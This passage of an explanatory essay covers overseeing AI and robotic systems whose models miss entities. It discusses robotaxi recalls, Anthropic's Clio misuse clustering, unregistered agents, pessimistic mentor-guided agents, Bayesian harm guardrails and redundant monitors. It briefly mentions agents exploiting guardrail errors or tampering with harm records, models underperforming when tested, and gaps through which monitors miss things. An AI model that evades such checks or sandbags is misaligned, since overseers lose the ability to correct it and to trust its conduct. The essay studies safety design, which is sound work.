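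California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo issued two new recalls days later (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles and that the eleven autumn events caused no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, Waymo's remedy was to keep its cars off freeways altogether. This is crude, but it works even if the software can't recognise a closed lane.

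Two other Waymo recalls look similar, but in both the software had detected what was in the road and had the wrong rule for what to do next. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped for school buses and then moved off too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars detected flooded lanes but might only slow down.

None of these cases gives a rate of failure. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to that June and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A car can therefore have serious gaps in its model and still injure far fewer people than human drivers do. But the comparison doesn't measure how often the model is incomplete, because a car that drives through a closed lane and hits nobody isn't counted as an injury crash.

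### Finding uses of AI that nobody had listed

Companies that provide language models monitor how people use them, usually with a set of classifiers that are each trained to detect one kind of harm, such as fraud or instructions for weapons. When a new kind of misuse appears, there is no classifier trained to detect it.

Clio, a system that Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described in December 2024, starts without a list of harms:

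1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted done.
2. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups those that are close together.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a description that leave out private details.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse.

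In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

In real conversations, Anthropic's Clio system found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged them one by one had nothing to detect. The evidence was the number of near-identical requests, much as counting robots can reveal an eleventh that looks like the other ten.

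Tamkin and colleagues also looked for groups where Clio's ratings differed from those of the existing classifiers. The classifiers had missed some harmful material that users asked Claude to translate. They had also raised false alarms on job seekers' CVs and on combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. In these cases the harm was already on the list, and clustering exposed a form of it that the classifier didn't cover.

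In February 2025 Anthropic described a related method for models that operate a computer. The method summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal patterns such as a click farm, where each click is harmless by itself.

Clustering doesn't need a list of harms, but it does require choosing what to summarise. If the summaries state only the task, two users who want the same computer script for different purposes end up in the same group. Clio also leaves out groups with too few users or conversations to protect privacy, so it is poorly suited to finding a single dangerous conversation. Clio only proposes groups, so in the spam case somebody still had to recognise what the group was and decide that it mattered.

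### Agents missing from an organisation's register

An organisation that uses AI agents may keep a register of them, with the files and accounts each one can reach. An agent that an employee sets up without telling anyone will be missing from that register. If the agent signs in with the employee's own account, the access log attributes its actions to the employee, and the only clue that there are two entities may be unusual activity, such as 3,000 files opened at four in the morning.

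Evidence on how common unregistered agents are comes mostly from surveys, often by companies that sell software for tracking agents. Microsoft, for example, reported in February 2026 that 29% of employees had used AI agents their employers hadn't approved. That figure suggests the problem is widespread, but it is a poor estimate of how many agents are missing from registers. One employee may run five agents or have tried one for an afternoon, and an organisation may have approved an agent without registering it.

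An organisation can find agents missing from its register by comparing it with a record that doesn't rely on employees' declarations, such as network traffic to AI providers. If the register lists 40 active agents and the traffic reveals 50, of which 30 are registered, the organisation has found 20 unregistered agents. The capture–recapture formula then gives an estimated total of about 67, so about seven more agents appear in neither record.

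The true number is probably higher, because employees who register their agents are more likely to run them on the office network. An agent that its owner runs on a home computer and pays for privately is unlikely to appear in either record.

### How gaps come to light

These discoveries are a biased sample of what models leave out, because a gap becomes known when it causes harm or another observer notices it. Most gaps may cause no harm and go unnoticed.

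Cruise's figures show how long a gap can stay hidden. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that its cars' flawed response to collisions could cause a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total when the crash happened. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven the same distance again without learning of the flaw.

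Even after Cruise knew what to look for, it needed about three weeks to search its driving records and run simulations because the circumstances were rare. Before the crash, nobody had a reason to search for a pedestrian lying on the ground in front of a car.

Outside observers find some gaps earlier. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of its investigation of Cruise, the agency opened the investigation because of two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. Investigators then analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and five of those ended in a collision. Near misses therefore provide much more evidence than crashes. But if a car fails to register a pedestrian and passes them by luck, the incident is unlikely to be reported unless somebody else saw it.

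Engineers can't reliably estimate how many gaps exist from the number they know about unless they also know what fraction gets discovered. Ten known gaps would imply a total of about 20 if half of all gaps are discovered, but about 10,000 if one in a thousand is. Applying capture–recapture to a company's own reviews and complaints from the public would again give too low a total, because staff and bystanders notice the same failures, such as a car driving through a police roadblock, and overlook the same ones, such as a car misjudging an empty crosswalk.

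The bias also affects which kinds of gap investigators find. In Tempe and San Francisco the sensors had recorded the person, so investigators could compare the recording with the software's labels. If a car's sensors record nothing of an entity, its logs contain only an unexplained jolt or nothing unusual. Failures of representation are therefore more likely to be published than failures of sensing, so we can't tell from the published cases which is more common.

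Robotaxis are also unusually easy to investigate, because they record their surroundings, drive in public and have a regulator that collects crash reports. By contrast, an unregistered agent that copies the wrong customer's data into a spreadsheet may leave only an ordinary entry in an access log, under the name of an employee who was allowed to open the file.

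## Oversight designs that allow for what the model lacks

An overseer can sometimes prevent harm from an entity it has never detected. For example, a locked door stops an eleventh robot even if the overseer's register lists only ten. Designs that allow for an incomplete model differ mainly in what the model must still include.

### Permitting only what is listed

A default-deny rule permits listed actors and actions and blocks everything else. Suppose the warehouse doors open only for robots whose digital keys are on a list of ten. If an eleventh robot, R11, tries to open a door, the door stays shut. The overseer can block R11 without having a concept of it, and would block a drone in the same way.

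The rule resembles the closed-world assumption, but it treats anything unlisted as lacking permission instead of as nonexistent. If R11 is missing from the list, it still exists, but it has no permission because the designer decided that unlisted entities have none. An incomplete list therefore leads to unnecessary refusals, such as keeping a replacement robot outside until someone registers it, and not to false beliefs.

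In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder paired this rule with another, that a system should check every access to every object. Default-deny works only where every action has to pass a gate that the overseer controls. R11 has to go through a door to enter a locked storeroom, but it can cross the open floor without passing any gate. Likewise, an AI agent whose only network connection runs through a filter can reach only the listed sites. If its computer has a second connection, the list doesn't restrict what the agent does over that one.

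Even a gate that covers everything can let through something it should block. An unregistered agent that signs in with an employee's account has that employee's permissions. A listed action may also be broader than whoever wrote the list realised. For example, "Run a Python script" covers an unlimited number of effects.

### Responding without identifying

On the open floor, the overseer can use a category broad enough to include things nobody has listed, such as the "occupied space" that made Cruise's robotaxi brake. The category helps only if the response to it is safe for anything that might belong there, and the response to Uber's label "other" wasn't.

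A designer can work out a safe response from limits on what any object could do. Suppose R3 travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops in 1 second after travelling 1 metre. If nothing in the building moves faster than 3 metres per second, an approaching object covers at most 3 metres in that time. R3 will therefore stop before anything reaches it if it brakes whenever its scanner detects an object within 4 metres plus an allowance for the scanner's delay.

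This works for R11, a trolley or a person walking, and the overseer doesn't have to tell them apart. It fails for a drone that flies at 8 metres per second or stays above the scanner's beam. The designer has to get the speed limit and the scanner's coverage right, but no longer has to list every kind of object.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent to avoid failures that its designers can't describe in advance. It starts with a prior over many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. At each step the agent does the following:

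1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a number β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts for each plan.
3. It prefers the plan for which this worst case is best.
4. It lets a mentor, such as a human operator, choose the action if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

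In the safety proof, E is an event that has never happened. One of the world-models, μ_E, matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Past observations fit μ_E and the true model equally well, because the two have made the same predictions so far. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps μ_E, so an action that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another action or defers to the mentor.

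Let w(μ_E) be the prior probability of that model. The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

If w(μ_E) is one in a million, keeping this below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. The agent must then plan for the worst case among models that cover all but a hundred-millionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period under the mentor's control could raise the true model's probability before the agent takes over.

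They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as its mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. They give no upper bound on how long this takes.

All of this assumes realizability, so the bound doesn't apply if the true world isn't among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter make this assumption much easier to accept by including every world that a computer program could simulate. However, no computer can do the calculation over that set, and they offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

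The theorem also defines events by the agent's own history of actions and observations. If no sensor registers R11, that history is the same whether or not R11 is in aisle 4, so "R3 enters aisle 4" is an event under this definition but "R3 enters aisle 4 while R11 is there" is not. After R3 has safely entered the empty aisle a hundred times, entering it while R11 is there would not count as unprecedented.

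### A simpler version from 2026

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, produce similar caution by widening the range of rewards the agent considers possible. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow rewards as low as −L. An agent used to high rewards then risks losing far more from an unfamiliar plan than it could gain.

Suppose L is 1,000 and familiar behaviour earns 0.9 per step. A new plan would earn 1 per step but has a 0.1% chance of leading to −1,000 forever. Its expected value is 0.999 − 1, or about zero, so the agent keeps to the familiar behaviour. If even the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

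Ebtekar and Cohen prove a tighter safety bound than the 2020 one and give a rate at which the agent catches up with its best mentor. The rate depends on a mentor also taking control at random times, so the agent can learn from it. In their schedule, the chance of starting such a period at step *t* is *t*^(−1/3), and each period lasts ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ measures how much the agent values future rewards. The mentor's share of steps shrinks toward zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, a mentor would still control about 70% of steps around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth.

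The result still assumes that the true environment is in the agent's set of models. Ebtekar and Cohen's design requires less of the mentor, who only has to know a safe action when in control. Cohen and Hutter had pointed out that a person who instead watches an agent and intervenes may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a pessimistic imitator of a trusted person. Roughly speaking, an ordinary Bayesian imitator avoids anything it knows the person would never do, whereas the pessimistic one avoids anything the person *might* never do, including in situations where it doesn't know how the person would behave. As a result, it sometimes refuses to choose any action.

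### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that the Bayesian approach needs a prior that contains the true world, or a close approximation of it, and a posterior that can be computed. Their own agent has no world model, but it needs a measure of distance between situations and a set of policies that includes the mentor's.

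The agent tries to maximise the probability of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. If it has a 99.9% chance at each step, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that asking for help isn't enough by itself. Their example divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent can't learn from help in one section what is safe in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks a mentor for help 1,000 times. It has no guidance in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

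The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class simple enough to learn. It also assumes local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance *d* apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other adds at most *Ld* to the risk, for some constant *L*. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but it asks the mentor unless the mentor has already chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation. Over time, both the added risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking approach zero.

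*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to agents that must also earn high reward where some actions can't be undone. The limit on the number of questions grows as T^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where T is the number of steps and *n* the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for one measurement, and about 534,000 for ten.

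If R11 doesn't affect the agent's measurements, the algorithm's distance measure puts an aisle with R11 in it at distance zero from the same aisle when empty. The agent then treats the situation as familiar and reuses advice that was safe only for the empty aisle. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that they assume total observability and the equivalent of a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They say the algorithm, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, is not ready for practical use.

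### When nobody is available to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) notes that it may be impractical to give every AI system a human supervisor. The paper's agent can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which always gives a reward of zero. It follows the policy only in a trusted region around familiar inputs, and only where the evidence hasn't already established that the policy does harm.

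They also prove that this kind of caution has a limit. Suppose all inputs are so unfamiliar that the agent could lose 999 by trying the policy once, but the policy might instead gain 1 on each of 1,000 steps. The agent can't learn which is true by abstaining, so any algorithm must either risk the loss or give up a possible gain of 1,000.

The design also requires abstaining to be safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a drone in flight can't. An overseer also doesn't prevent harm by doing nothing while R11 approaches a person.

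### A bound on the probability of harm

The overseer can instead compare theories about what an action will do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. The paper compares this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote may be wrong, but the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the correct member's.

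Suppose the overseer is deciding whether to send R3 down aisle 4.

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| The aisle is clear | 60% | 0.1% |
| A box has fallen at the far end | 30% | 1% |
| A listed robot has stalled in the aisle | 8% | 40% |
| R3's brakes have failed | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of a collision is 5.4%, so a guardrail that used the average and a 10% limit would let R3 proceed. Bengio and colleagues' main guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 5%, it keeps the stalled-robot theory (8/98 is about 8%) and drops the failed-brakes theory (2/100 is 2%). The highest chance of a collision under the remaining theories is 40%, so R3 stays where it is.

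If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's figure for any action at any step. This guarantee holds even if the data aren't independent. But if the true theory is missing from the table, its prior is zero, so no positive α meets the condition.

Suppose R11 is in the aisle and the true chance of a collision is 50%. Tests then rule out a stalled robot and failed brakes. The guardrail lowers its estimate to 1% and lets R3 go.

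More data doesn't necessarily correct this. Bengio and colleagues note that when the data are independent and the list contains no true theory, probability shifts to the theories that come closest to the truth in predicting the observations. Such a theory can predict nearly every meter reading correctly and still give the wrong chance of a collision. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes an agent in this position as acting rationally on a wrong model.

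The guardrail has an advantage over a detector when someone has listed the entity but no sensor can confirm it. A robot running on its own battery leaves the power meter unchanged, so the readings never make the theory that it exists less probable relative to the theory that it doesn't. If the theory that it exists starts with enough probability, it stays in the set and keeps the overseer cautious without any alarm. Bengio and colleagues make this argument about two theories of harm, one in which harm occurs and one in which somebody records it. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so the guardrail can keep both and block an action that would tamper with the records.

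The test of the guardrails used a game with ten options, in which a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With a small α, the guardrails prevented most explosions but blocked nearly every action, while with an α near 1 they blocked few actions and allowed frequent explosions. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories. The true theory was always one of at most 1,024 that the agent considered, so the test doesn't show how the guardrails perform when the true theory is missing.

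Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including excessive caution, the amount of computation needed to find the probabilities, and the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in the harm estimate. They suggest that bounds based on partial explanations might remove the need for one theory that is right about everything. In their 2026 paper, Ebtekar and Cohen still assume a complete true model.

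### Verifying actions against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader research programme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that either proves the system meets the specification or bounds the chance that it won't.

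The proof applies to the world model. So that it also applies to the real world, the definition requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of what might happen. If R11 is missing from the model, the verifier can correctly prove that R3 will hit none of the ten listed robots, but R3 can still hit R11.

Overestimating is the programme's best protection against this. For example, the model can allow a whole set of behaviours for a person instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier then has to prove safety for each one. The four-metre braking rule is a small proof of this kind, and it holds for any object within the speed limit, whether or not the object is listed.

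Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from none, through learned simulators and models that experts have audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. They concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because many safety questions depend on starting conditions. For example, an overseer could use the laws of motion to predict where R11 will go once it knows R11's position, but not to find out whether R11 is in the building.

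Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million and 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is correct, but using it requires estimating ε, including how often an entity missing from the model will matter.

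They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a plan to move a box needs a model of whatever could stop the box from moving, whereas a proof that nobody gets hurt needs a model of everyone nearby. Finally, they reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can examine them.

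As of 2026, guaranteed safe AI is still mainly a research programme. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model while building a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to analyse. The agents would also detect and correct deviations from their specifications. The paper cites existing work on several components, including learned models whose error can be measured, but presents the complete system as a goal.

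### Overseers with different gaps

A second overseer can detect some of the entities the first one misses. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous entities. If their misses are independent, 1% of those entities (0.1 × 0.1) go undetected. If they miss exactly the same entities, 10% go undetected, and the second overseer adds nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about redundant components, whose failure rates multiply only if the failures are independent.

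It is hard to make overseers' misses independent when some entities are difficult for all of them to detect. Suppose each overseer misses 10% of dangerous entities, and 8% of dangerous entities give off no signal that any sensor in the building can detect. Each overseer then misses about 2.2% of the remaining entities. Even if those other misses are independent, two overseers together miss 8.04% of all dangerous entities. Adding a third reduces this to just over 8.00%, whereas three fully independent overseers would miss only 0.1%.

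Building systems separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson took 27 versions of a program, written independently by students at two universities, and tested them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two language models trained on much of the same text may well share gaps too, and if they are given the same camera feed, they will share its blind spots.

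A different source of information is therefore more useful than a second opinion on the same source. A purchase ledger lists R11 if the company bought it, even if the robot never transmits a signal. The ledger won't list a robot on loan, but an insurance schedule or a count at the gate might include it. An overseer needs only names or totals to compare these records, so it can find the discrepancy without knowing what R11 does.

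### People as reviewers

A human reviewer has a different model of the world, often with concepts the overseer lacks. For example, a technician who has never read the register can recognise a drone. But reviewers also miss things. Physicians missed most of the omissions in AI-drafted messages, and a reviewer who reads only the overseer's summary is limited to what the overseer represents.

Training an AI system to take over from the reviewer can bring the gap back. Ebtekar and Cohen describe an earlier method in which a person blocks catastrophic actions until an AI overseer trained on those interventions can take over. The overseer learns from the dangers that arose while the person was watching, so if no drone appeared in that period, its training data contains no example of blocking one.

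AI tools could instead help people ask better questions. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training an assistant on a very large number of experiments on another AI model. The assistant would turn a question such as "in which kinds of task does the model do worse when told it is being tested?" into a short program with a blank for the answer. It would then propose an answer, which a person could check by running the program. The answer may be something nobody had thought of, which is an improvement on a fixed list, but someone still has to think of asking about deliberate underperformance.

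Reviewers of AI systems may also lose some of their evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode, such as models reasoning in readable text.

### What caution costs

All these designs produce unnecessary stops or questions, and dangerous cases are usually rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and an overseer flags 90% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. Out of a million cases, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or about 1 in 112, would be correct. Reviewing all the flags at two minutes each would take about 336 hours.

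For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Adding a second overseer with the same error rates can help with false alarms or with misses, depending on how the designer combines them. If the errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| When the system raises an alarm | Dangerous cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
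| One overseer flags the case | 90 of 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| Either of two flags it | 99 of 100 | 19,898 | 1 in 202 |
| Both flag it | 81 of 100 | 100 | 45% |

If the overseers make identical errors, the second and third rows are the same as the first. The detection rate could be far below 90% for a kind of entity that no tester thought of, while the false alarms continue as before.

A cheap response can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. If an accident costs $10,000 and stopping always prevents it, stopping for a flag that is real 1 time in 112 saves about $89 on average. A ten-second pause for R3 costs much less. Closing the building for an hour probably costs more, so the overseer should pause the robot first and close the building only if a second source confirms the alarm.
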